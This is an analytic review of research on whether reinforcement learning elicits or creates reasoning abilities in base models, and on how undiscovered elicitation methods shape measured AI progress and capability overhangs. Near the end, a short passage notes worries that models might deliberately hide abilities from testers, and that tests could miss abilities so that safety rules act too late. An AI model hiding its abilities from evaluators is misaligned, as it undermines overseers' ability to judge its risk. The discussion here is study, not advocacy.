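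Reading the reasoning is a more direct check. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved at least once, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. On AIME, a much harder mathematics contest, they found one for five of six. Lucky guesses are also very unlikely in programming, because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

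However, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had found that the base model overtook the same trained model as the number of attempts grew. So at least for this pair, the result seems to depend on how strictly one grades the reasoning.

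### Getting the gain without the training

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get a trained model's scores from a base model that gives only one final answer. Their method, power sampling, favours whole responses to which the base model gives a high probability. If p(x) is that probability for a response x, then:

chance of choosing x is proportional to p(x)⁴

A response that was twice as likely as another therefore becomes sixteen times as likely. To approximate this, a program picks a random point in a draft and has the model rewrite everything after it. The program then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule based on their probabilities, and repeats the process. Lowering the temperature, a standard setting for how random the output is, favours likely words one at a time, while power sampling also accounts for the likelihood of the text that could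 follow each word.

The trained models in this comparison had practised on mathematics problems. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems.

| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
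| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered about 87% of the apparent gain from training for both models. A low temperature alone, which every tester could already set, recovered 67% for one model and 54% for the other. Power sampling used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 120 AIME problems and found no consistent improvement, while training raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. On MATH-500, power sampling helped three base models but recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from training.

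This disagreement arises partly because Zhang, Lu and colleagues already used a fairly low temperature for their baseline. If we measure Karan and Du's results from their own low-temperature scores, power sampling recovers 61% and 70% of the remaining gain. That is still much more than 27%, so differences between the models or their training probably matter too.

Fixing only the first two tokens of a base model's response takes far less compute and sometimes works better. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) started Olmo-3-7B's responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay". This raised its score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the trained version. Starting Qwen3-14B's responses with "Alright," raised its score from 72% to 87%, about level with its trained version.

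Wang and colleagues found these openings without using any correct answers. They listed openings that the base model was already likely to write, sampled 16 responses after each one on 30 practice problems, and chose the opening whose responses agreed most on the final answer. Longer responses don't explain the whole gain, because some other openings produced responses twice as long but scored below the plain base model.

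Zhang, Lu and colleagues found that making Qwen3-4B-Base start with "Alright" raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 13.2%, an increase equal to 35% of the gain from training. Using rules to insert "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate how the trained model stops to check its work, cut the score to 4.5%. The timing of the checks seems to matter more than the word itself.

### Borrowing the trained model's judgement

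Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested that idea by changing the base model's internal activity while it wrote. They first sorted the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that induced that behaviour.

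The base model wrote the text in the resulting hybrid. Whenever the two models disagreed about the next token, a classifier drawn from the trained model selected which behaviour to induce. For four models trained by reinforcement learning, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gain across three mathematics tests while steering only about 5% to 12% of tokens. The hybrids did worse than the plain base models when random directions replaced the learned ones.

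The larger models recovered less of the gain on harder problems. The 32-billion-parameter hybrid recovered 94% of the gain on GSM8K but 60% on MATH-500, where it scored 81.8% and the trained model scored 95.8%.

For four distilled models, the hybrids recovered only about 8% on average. Venhoff and colleagues give 11%, which matches the average if it includes QwQ-32B, a model that learned from both examples and reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use behaviours it already has, while distillation also adds new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery may instead be because their directions suit distilled models less well.

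Zhang, Lu and colleagues used an even simpler hybrid. Where the two models' choices of next token differed, which was for about 4% of tokens, it used the trained model's choice. The hybrid scored 18.4% on AIME, recovering 90.5% of the gain.

Both experiments are good evidence that the base model can carry out most of the work, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have got these scores earlier, because both hybrids use the trained model throughout. Four per cent of a 6,000-token solution is about 240 choices, and some may decide whether the answer is right.

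### Problems that the base model never solves

In May 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reported in *ProRL* that longer training let a model solve problems the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. They trained for many more steps on a wide range of tasks, and periodically reset the reference model, an earlier copy that training normally keeps the new model close to. This result seriously challenges Yue and colleagues, whose trained models mostly came from shorter runs on narrower material.

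An outside test found less evidence of new abilities. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) collected 181 competition problems and identified, for each model tested, the subset it had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. The model released by Liu and colleagues still performed poorly on the problems its base model had failed. But the benchmark contains only school-level mathematics, on which base models have already been trained heavily, so longer training may add more in other areas.

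Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. After they trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics, its pass@1 on a puzzle called BoxNet rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On most of their other tests, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose but pass@1024 fell.

Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the training created a new ability. Suppose a base model solves a puzzle once in 5,000 attempts on average, which gives it a 19% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. If training makes the same solution ten times as likely, that chance rises to 87%. Cheng, Huang and colleagues argue mathematically that making rare strategies more common can raise pass@k without adding new ones.

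A falling average across problems doesn't prove that training added no abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving others that the base model had solved. These losses offset more of the gains as training continued.

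Agents that use tools might gain more from training, since they can learn to combine several actions. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model to answer questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. Out of 100 questions, the trained agent solved five that the original had failed in 64 attempts, and failed one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues present this as a real expansion, but if training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still occur about one time in five. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the agent gained three problems and lost three.

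The clearest case of a created ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), which used families of programming problems that the base model never solved completely. Standard reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so it can't improve the model when every attempt fails. The experiment therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly, and by the end the model solved nearly all the problems.

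Easier practice problems can help a model learn a task it has never solved. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model that had never solved a hard search task learned to do so after training on a mixture of easy and hard versions. It is hard to describe that as drawing out an existing skill, unless the base model had a success rate too low to measure.

### A test for elicited abilities

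An ability counts as elicited to the extent that a cheap method, one that does not itself supply the answer, recovers it from the older weights. The share is:

elicited share = [S(base, cheap method) − S(base, ordinary method)] ÷ [S(trained, ordinary method) − S(base, ordinary method)]

The tester should choose the method before seeing the test questions and should not use an answer key or a newer model. The tester should use the same ordinary method, temperature and token limit for both models, and report how much more the cheap method costs to run than the ordinary one.

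| Method | Base model | With the method | Trained model | Share recovered | Help from the trained model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opening tokens, Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42% | 78% | 75% | all | none |
| Power sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 74.8% | 78.5% | 87% | none |
| "Alright", Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.0% | 13.2% | 19.3% | 35% | supplied the word |
| Steering, Qwen2.5-32B, MATH-500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | throughout |
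| Borrowed tokens, Qwen3-4B, AIME | 10.0% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 90.5% | throughout |

The methods in the first two rows pass the test, although power sampling takes a moderate amount of compute. The third nearly passes, since one fixed word can't contain the answers to 120 problems. The last two don't pass. So for these small open models, most of the gain on MATH-500 was already available from the base model. On AIME, the share of the gain that was already available varies between models. One opening word recovered only about a third of it for Qwen3-4B, but Wang and colleagues' two opening tokens brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version on the 2024 problems.

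These shares are lower bounds, because someone may find a better method that uses little compute. They also come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, and developers of leading models may train for much longer and on more varied tasks. Applying the shares to o1 or its successors would therefore be risky.

Pass@k can count as a low-effort method when something other than the answer key can pick out the correct attempt. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 100 times and keep the program that passes. A student with a mathematics problem usually has no such check. The same pass@100 score could therefore represent a usable ability in programming but only a hint of one in mathematics.

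It is hard to say whether training draws out an ability or creates one when a task combines skills the model already has. Suppose a problem takes fifteen steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It has about a 3% chance of solving the problem even once in 1,024 attempts, so a tester would probably record the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the model's success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the problem 21% of the time on the first try. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes this kind of improvement as a new ability, though one could equally say that the model got better at fifteen skills it already had.

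*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests testing the steps separately from the whole task. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, training can amplify them. If it can do each step but never combines them, it has to learn the combination, and if it can't do the steps, it has to learn those first. In experiments with three small models, some could do every step reliably but learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution. A few examples of complete solutions were enough to get the learning started. An analyst could reasonably call the ability elicited in the first case and created in the third, and report the second case separately.

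Light further training is also a borderline method. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), an add-on with less than 0.5% as many parameters as the base model matched the trained model's scores on MATH-500 and GSM8K. The add-on's small size alone doesn't rule out new knowledge, because even 0.27% of an 8-billion-parameter model is more than 20 million parameters, and the add-on learned from the trained model.

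A base model may already have been trained on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. Developers now often include such reasoning in mid-training, a stage between ordinary pre-training and reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found that "Okay" opened 83% of the machine-written reasoning examples in Olmo-3-7B's mid-training data. When they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller version of that data and repeated the mid-training, starting responses with "Chicken" gave a score of 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% without the replacement.

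The two opening tokens draw out an ability that Olmo-3-7B had before reinforcement learning, but its developers had already trained the model on examples of the same kind of reasoning. The result doesn't show that a base model from 2023 could have done the same. To date part of the 2024 jump to 2023, an analyst would have to run the test on weights from that year.

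## Do undiscovered methods make progress look smoother or more abrupt?

Undiscovered methods can make progress look either smoother or more abrupt. If models hold an ability for years and someone then finds an easy way to draw it out, scores jump even though no model has improved. A real jump looks more like steady growth if training adds a lot of ability at once and people learn to use it bit by bit.

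Which of these happens depends on how the elicitation gap changes over time. If a model's attainable score is what it could get with the best possible method, then:

yearly rise in measured score = yearly rise in attainable score − yearly rise in the gap

A constant 12-point gap between measured and real capability doesn't change the shape of the trend. Measured progress is slower than real progress while the gap widens, and faster while it narrows.

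### Four ways a method can change the curve

| What happens | Best published score | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| Small methods arrive often and spread fast | Rises a little at a time | Rises in steps, as developers release models |
| One large method helps every existing model | Jumps when someone finds it | Stays the same that day |
| People slowly learn to use a newly trained ability | Climbs over months or years | Jumps when the model comes out |
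| A method works only on strong models | Jumps when the method or the strong model arrives, whichever is later | Rises steeply once models are strong enough |

Methods that bring small gains make progress look smoother because they appear between model releases. A developer might release a major model once or twice a year, but anyone can publish a better prompt at any time. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the AI risk assessment group SaferAI, tried to estimate how fast such methods improve a fixed model. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient, partly because nobody knew how well different methods combine. For example, if ten methods all prevent the same kind of mistake, the tenth will add very little.

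Scaffolds can also make the next model's gains less surprising. In a 2023 forum discussion, one participant pointed to Voyager, a scaffold that let a language model play the video game Minecraft fairly well by writing code. They argued that someone will often build a clumsy scaffold that does a task passably before a developer trains a model to do it well. The trained model then improves on the best earlier result by less than it improves on the previous model without a scaffold. Another participant replied that a developer who wanted to solve the task would mostly use reinforcement learning, so the scaffold would hardly affect the final performance. That may be true, but a scaffold that comes first can still make progress look smoother.

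A method that greatly helps every existing model has the opposite effect. If it adds the same number of points to every model, retesting the older ones raises the whole retrospective series and removes the jump. Methods this uniform are hard to find, because most help some models much more than others. SWE-agent came fairly close in 2024, when it greatly raised the SWE-bench scores of both GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus.

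Slow discovery of prompting methods can hide a jump in capability that came from training. Suppose a new model could score 20 points above the trend, but only with four methods that add 5 points each. People know one of them on release day and find the others at six-month intervals. If scores normally rise by 10 points a year, the model is two years ahead of the trend, yet no single step is larger than 5 points, or half a year of progress. Counting the release-day step, the record gains 35 points over eighteen months instead of the usual 15. An analyst would probably see temporarily faster progress and miss the level shift.

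When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew how much the model could do (quoted in Willison, 2023). He expected people to find out collectively over the coming years.

People may take time to notice a jump in capability even when they can already use it. Willison (2026), in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, recalled that coding agents became good in November 2025, after OpenAI and Anthropic had spent most of the year on reinforcement learning, but that this took a while to become clear. By his informal count, the title of "best" model passed between different companies' models five times that month, which probably made the change harder to see.

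A method that works only on strong models can turn gradual improvement into a jump. Consider another invented example, in which a scaffold tells a model to check each step of a task. The check corrects some wrong steps but spoils some right ones:

new accuracy per step = accuracy × (1 − share spoiled) + (1 − accuracy) × share corrected

Suppose a scaffold has a model check each step of a twenty-step task. A weak model gets 80% of steps right, and when it checks them, it corrects 20% of its mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct steps. Its accuracy stays at 80%, so it completes the task about 1% of the time with or without the scaffold. A stronger model gets 90% of steps right, corrects 60% of its mistakes and spoils 1% of its correct steps. The scaffold raises its accuracy per step to 95.1% and its success rate on the whole task from 12% to 37%. Most of the improvement from 1% to 37% requires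 both the better model and the scaffold.

Some programmers describe November 2025 in similar terms. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) called the combination of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Code a key moment for using AI. Willison (2026) wrote that models sometimes get better "in a way that tips across an invisible capability line", after which they can handle much harder coding problems. These are experienced users' impressions, and test results for the combination are mixed. Claude Code helped Opus 4.5 a great deal on CORE-Bench but made no clear difference on METR's tasks.

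### How large can the step be?

An elicitation overhang is a gap that has built up across existing models and that a new method could close quickly. Here is an invented example. Attainable scores rise by 10 points a year and measured scores by 7, starting from the same level. After four years the models could score 40 points more than at the start, but the record has gained only 28:

gap = (10 − 7) × 4 = 12 points

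If someone then finds a method that closes the whole gap, the record jumps by 12 points in a day. That looks like about 1.7 years of progress at the record's earlier rate of 7 points a year, but it is only 1.2 years at the models' actual rate of 10 points a year.

The same gap produces a different pattern if it closes slowly. Better models go on adding 10 points a year in the meantime:

| Time taken to close the gap | Total rise in the record during that time | Rise per year |
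|---|---|---|
| One day | 12 points | (a single step) |
| One year | 22 points | 22 points |
| Four years | 52 points | 13 points |

Catching up in one day produces a level shift, while catching up over four years looks like a change of slope from 7 points a year to 13. Neither rate can last. An analyst who assumed the 22-point year was the new normal would forecast another 44 points over the next two years, when improvements in the models could add only 20.

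A new method applied to existing models can't raise the record above the highest score that any of them could attain, so a larger rise would need a better model. If the record on a test is already 90 out of 100, it can also rise by at most ten points. METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it is harder to say how large a jump could be.

Nobody knows how large the gap is. Old records can give a minimum. CodeR's later result on SWE-bench Lite shows that the gap was at least 25 points when GPT-4 Turbo used the search-based method. For a current model, a tester can try to find hidden ability by training it further on good answers. But Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question" and warns that a model might do best with strategies that no human would demonstrate, or need more examples than the tester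 has.

### How fast can a gap close?

How abruptly progress appears depends on how much work it takes to find and use a method, and on how quickly the method spreads. A useful sentence in a prompt can spread to every user of a model in a day. Scaffolds take more work, and a training method has no effect until a developer applies it.

Davidson argued in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 that prompting and scaffolding could improve unusually fast. Such improvements usually require no retraining or large experiments, and when they do involve further training, it often takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the original model. They depend mainly on people thinking of new tricks. If AI systems could do all the work of AI researchers, there would suddenly be far more of that thinking. Davidson considered it possible, though far from certain, that software progress would then run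 ten times as fast, with ten years of improvements in prompting and scaffolding arriving in one year.

His talk included a toy calculation of whether such a search would speed up or slow down. The calculation was about making AI cheaper to run, but the logic is similar. One AI worker spends three months writing three research papers, which double the number of workers that the same chips can run. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two workers finish in two months and progress accelerates. If it takes eight, they need four months and progress slows. Elicitation is also limited by the model itself, because once a search has found everything the model can do, it can't find more until someone trains a better one.

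The gap can also persist after a method is published. When METR studied improvements to existing models in early 2024, it had to adapt an available version of ReAct to its tests, because the agent performed very poorly without changes to how it handled long outputs and time limits. METR also found that some well-known agent methods, including LATS, were designed for tasks where a model can submit several answers and get feedback on each, which METR's tasks did not allow. Adapting methods like these takes time, so a gap may close months later on one benchmark than on another.

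Running costs matter too. A method as expensive to run as LATS may set a record long before ordinary users adopt it.

The history of other technologies gives little reason to expect a sudden catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) considered the fear that a pause in AI development would end in a jump because computer hardware would keep improving during the pause. It looked for technologies that had caught up in this way after an interruption and concluded that there were none, though land speed records showed a partial catch-up that did not last. The United States Navy may have shown something similar between the world wars, but the size of a navy depends mostly on international politics.

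The history of ships and record-breaking cars is only weak evidence about prompting, because they take years to build, whereas a new prompt works immediately on every suitable model.

### Would drawing abilities out sooner make progress smoother?

In 2023 Paul Christiano defended his earlier work on training models from human ratings of their replies against critics who said it had sped up AI. He answered that holding back such improvements would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". He thought that ChatGPT had caused such a stir partly because people hadn't realized how much models had improved since GPT-3, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

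Later that year he applied the argument to agents. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on making agents out of them, he reasoned, a small further investment could produce a large improvement. Working on agents earlier would use up the easy gains before that happened. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would give back half a day later:

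net speed-up = time gained now × (1 − share given back)

Christiano was open to any share from 0 to 0.9, so the figure of one half is a rough judgement. He noted that the average share across all sources of progress must be zero, since bringing everything forward by a day makes everything happen exactly a day earlier. The share given back should be above average in areas with little investment, because they can easily expand later. He thought faster AI progress was probably harmful by 2023, but less harmful than it looked.

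Conjecture answered that closing gaps early only speeds up progress. It saw no clear distinction between removing an overhang and discovering new abilities, and warned that developers would build anything found early into their next models. Its main example, the slow spread of step-by-step prompting, was disputed. Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound. An extra $2 billion of investment, growing by 20% a year, is worth far more after ten years.

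Rohin Shah objected that this kind of compounding doesn't bring later progress forward by any more than the first step did. Suppose that total investment is $10 billion and the discovery raises it to $12 billion. With growth of 20% a year, the difference widens from $2 billion to about $12 billion over ten years, but the higher curve stays exactly one year ahead throughout. For Conjecture's argument to work, early discoveries would have to raise the growth rate, for instance by attracting people and money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

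The invented example of the 12-point gap illustrates the disagreement between Christiano and Conjecture. If people keep the gap closed from the beginning, measured scores rise by 10 points a year and reach 40 in the fourth year without a jump. If they discover nothing until the fourth year, scores rise to 28 and then jump to 40. Christiano's argument, in its simplest form, is that closing the gap early gives a smoother path to the same score. Conjecture is concerned that better scores in the first year would lead developers to build stronger models sooner. If attainable scores rose by 11 points a year as a result, the path would still be smooth but would reach 44 in the fourth year.

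So Christiano can be right about the shape of the curve even if Conjecture is right about its speed. Another participant argued that closing a gap early is clearly good only if someone would almost certainly close it anyway and closing it early has no lasting effect on investment or research. Both conditions are hard to check. A researcher from AI Impacts added that, in preliminary work on several technologies, large advances did not seem to affect the later rate of progress. That counts somewhat against Christiano's half-day figure, but the work was unpublished and used no rigorous statistics.

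### Is there a large overhang now?

The argument resumed in 2025, when a writer who had studied open models at Conjecture claimed that AI companies were creating an overhang of undiscovered abilities by moving on to new models before they understood the old ones. Most of GPT-3's now-familiar abilities were unknown when it was released, and the writer expected the same to be true of current models. If so, safety rules that depend on tests would take effect too late, because a model that had just reached a danger threshold in testing might already be well past it.

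Several readers thought there was little left to find. One guessed that the overhang had shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already drawn out the abilities that were easiest to reach. This reader conceded that using vastly more computation on each answer might give a preview of models six to twelve months away, but thought it would be too expensive to be practical. Another asked for a concrete example of a task that current models failed but could do with better elicitation. In this reader's experience, models failed on difficult bugs and unfamiliar code because they weren't intelligent enough.

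The writer replied by listing kinds of methods, such as better prompts, scaffolds and further training, and argued that failing to think of an example meant little. People in 2025 knew far more about using models than they had three years earlier, and would presumably learn more in the next three. This is a fair point about unknown methods, but it would apply equally whether the gap was large or small.

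A different reader proposed a more useful test, which is whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match the newest ones if people used the older models as well as possible. If they could, a retrospective series would be much flatter than the published record. The retests so far mostly suggest that they couldn't. With Medprompt, for example, GPT-4 still trailed o1-preview on medical exam questions. But retests can use only methods known today.

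Much of the debate was about commercial pressure. The writer cited the existence of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor as evidence that scaffolds make a large difference. A sceptic replied that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a command line, compared with 74% without that restriction. The sceptic added that METR had worked hard to improve its own agents, but had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for companies to improve the models' training. If thousands of paid engineers were already looking for ways to make models better at programming, an outsider was unlikely to find a large improvement that they had all missed.

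The same sceptic conceded that reasoning models had been a surprise of this kind, because they showed that existing models could gain a lot from better training after the initial stage. It was unclear how much more could be gained. Someone who judged in 2023 that new prompts and scaffolds would add little more could have been right about those methods and still have missed the overhang from better training.

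A participant in a related discussion argued more strongly that ordinary step-by-step prompting had never really brought out long reasoning, and that only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks had. Afterwards, researchers could get similar behaviour by training a model on s1, a set of just 1,000 written-out solutions. Nobody had that set earlier, so failed attempts to draw out long reasoning would have been poor evidence that the ability was absent. The two opening tokens that brought out Olmo-3-7B's reasoning are a similar case, though mid-training had prepared the model for them.

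Commercial effort on scaffolds is also uneven. One participant thought that agents made avoidable mistakes in VendingBench, a simulated vending business, and in AI Village, where agents use computers on open-ended projects. The participant estimated that people had put at least ten times as many hours into Claude Code as into the scaffold for either one. Anthropic had blamed insufficient scaffolding for many of the mistakes Claude made when running a small shop. Another participant replied that models are worse at using graphical interfaces than at programming, so more mistakes with those interfaces don't prove that the scaffold is at fault.

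One reply suggested roughly limiting the gap for such tasks by assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at messy work as it already is at the tasks it trained on. That is a cautious assumption for anyone worried about danger, but it could overestimate the model if messy work requires abilities that programming tests don't measure, or underestimate it if the model has unusual strengths that no one has tried to use.

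Another participant thought the overhang might grow as models improved, because current elicitation methods would eventually stop working well on very advanced systems, possibly gradually and without any obvious sign. Testers could then miss abilities that a model was not trying to hide, whereas other people usually worried about deliberate hiding. The participant called this a new argument and did not hold it strongly.

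On balance, the sceptics have the better case for programming and mathematics, where a large gain from a simple prompt seems unlikely because companies have searched hard and a computer can check the answers. Their case is weaker for open-ended work, and since reasoning models were a surprise that came from training, another can't be ruled out. A moderate overhang would also fit with smooth progress if it stayed about the same size. The reader who thought the overhang had shrunk couldn't tell whether the original post described a growing overhang or just a persistent one, and the writer replied that it had grown in some ways and shrunk in others.

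### Two meanings of "real progress"

When people disagree about whether a jump was real, some may mean what a model's weights could do with the best possible method, while others mean what people can get from the model with the methods they know. When someone found a better scaffold for GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, people could get considerably more from the model, but its best possible performance did not change. The retrospective series is closer to that best possible performance, and the as-reported series is closer to what people could get at the time.

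Which meaning of "progress" to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights should care about what the model could do, because other people can keep adding methods after the release and the developer can't take the weights back. Eli and Joel also make this argument about stolen weights. An economist studying wages or output has more reason to care about what people currently get from AI, because an ability that nobody knows how to use affects neither.

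Ordinary users can be far behind the published record. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical people use them. It found that, among subscribers to the same paid plan, ChatGPT generated seven times as many reasoning tokens for a user at the 95th percentile as for the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Among active users with business subscriptions, 14% had never used reasoning.

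These figures measure effort rather than results, and OpenAI calls them an imperfect proxy. Heavy users may have harder problems, in which case the typical user isn't missing much. To Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Willison (2026) quotes, talk of a gap seemed like a way for OpenAI to avoid admitting that its product didn't clearly fit what people wanted.

Much of this gap may never close if Evans is right that people don't need the capabilities they aren't using. But if OpenAI is right, teaching people to use existing models could noticeably raise productivity without changing any benchmark record.
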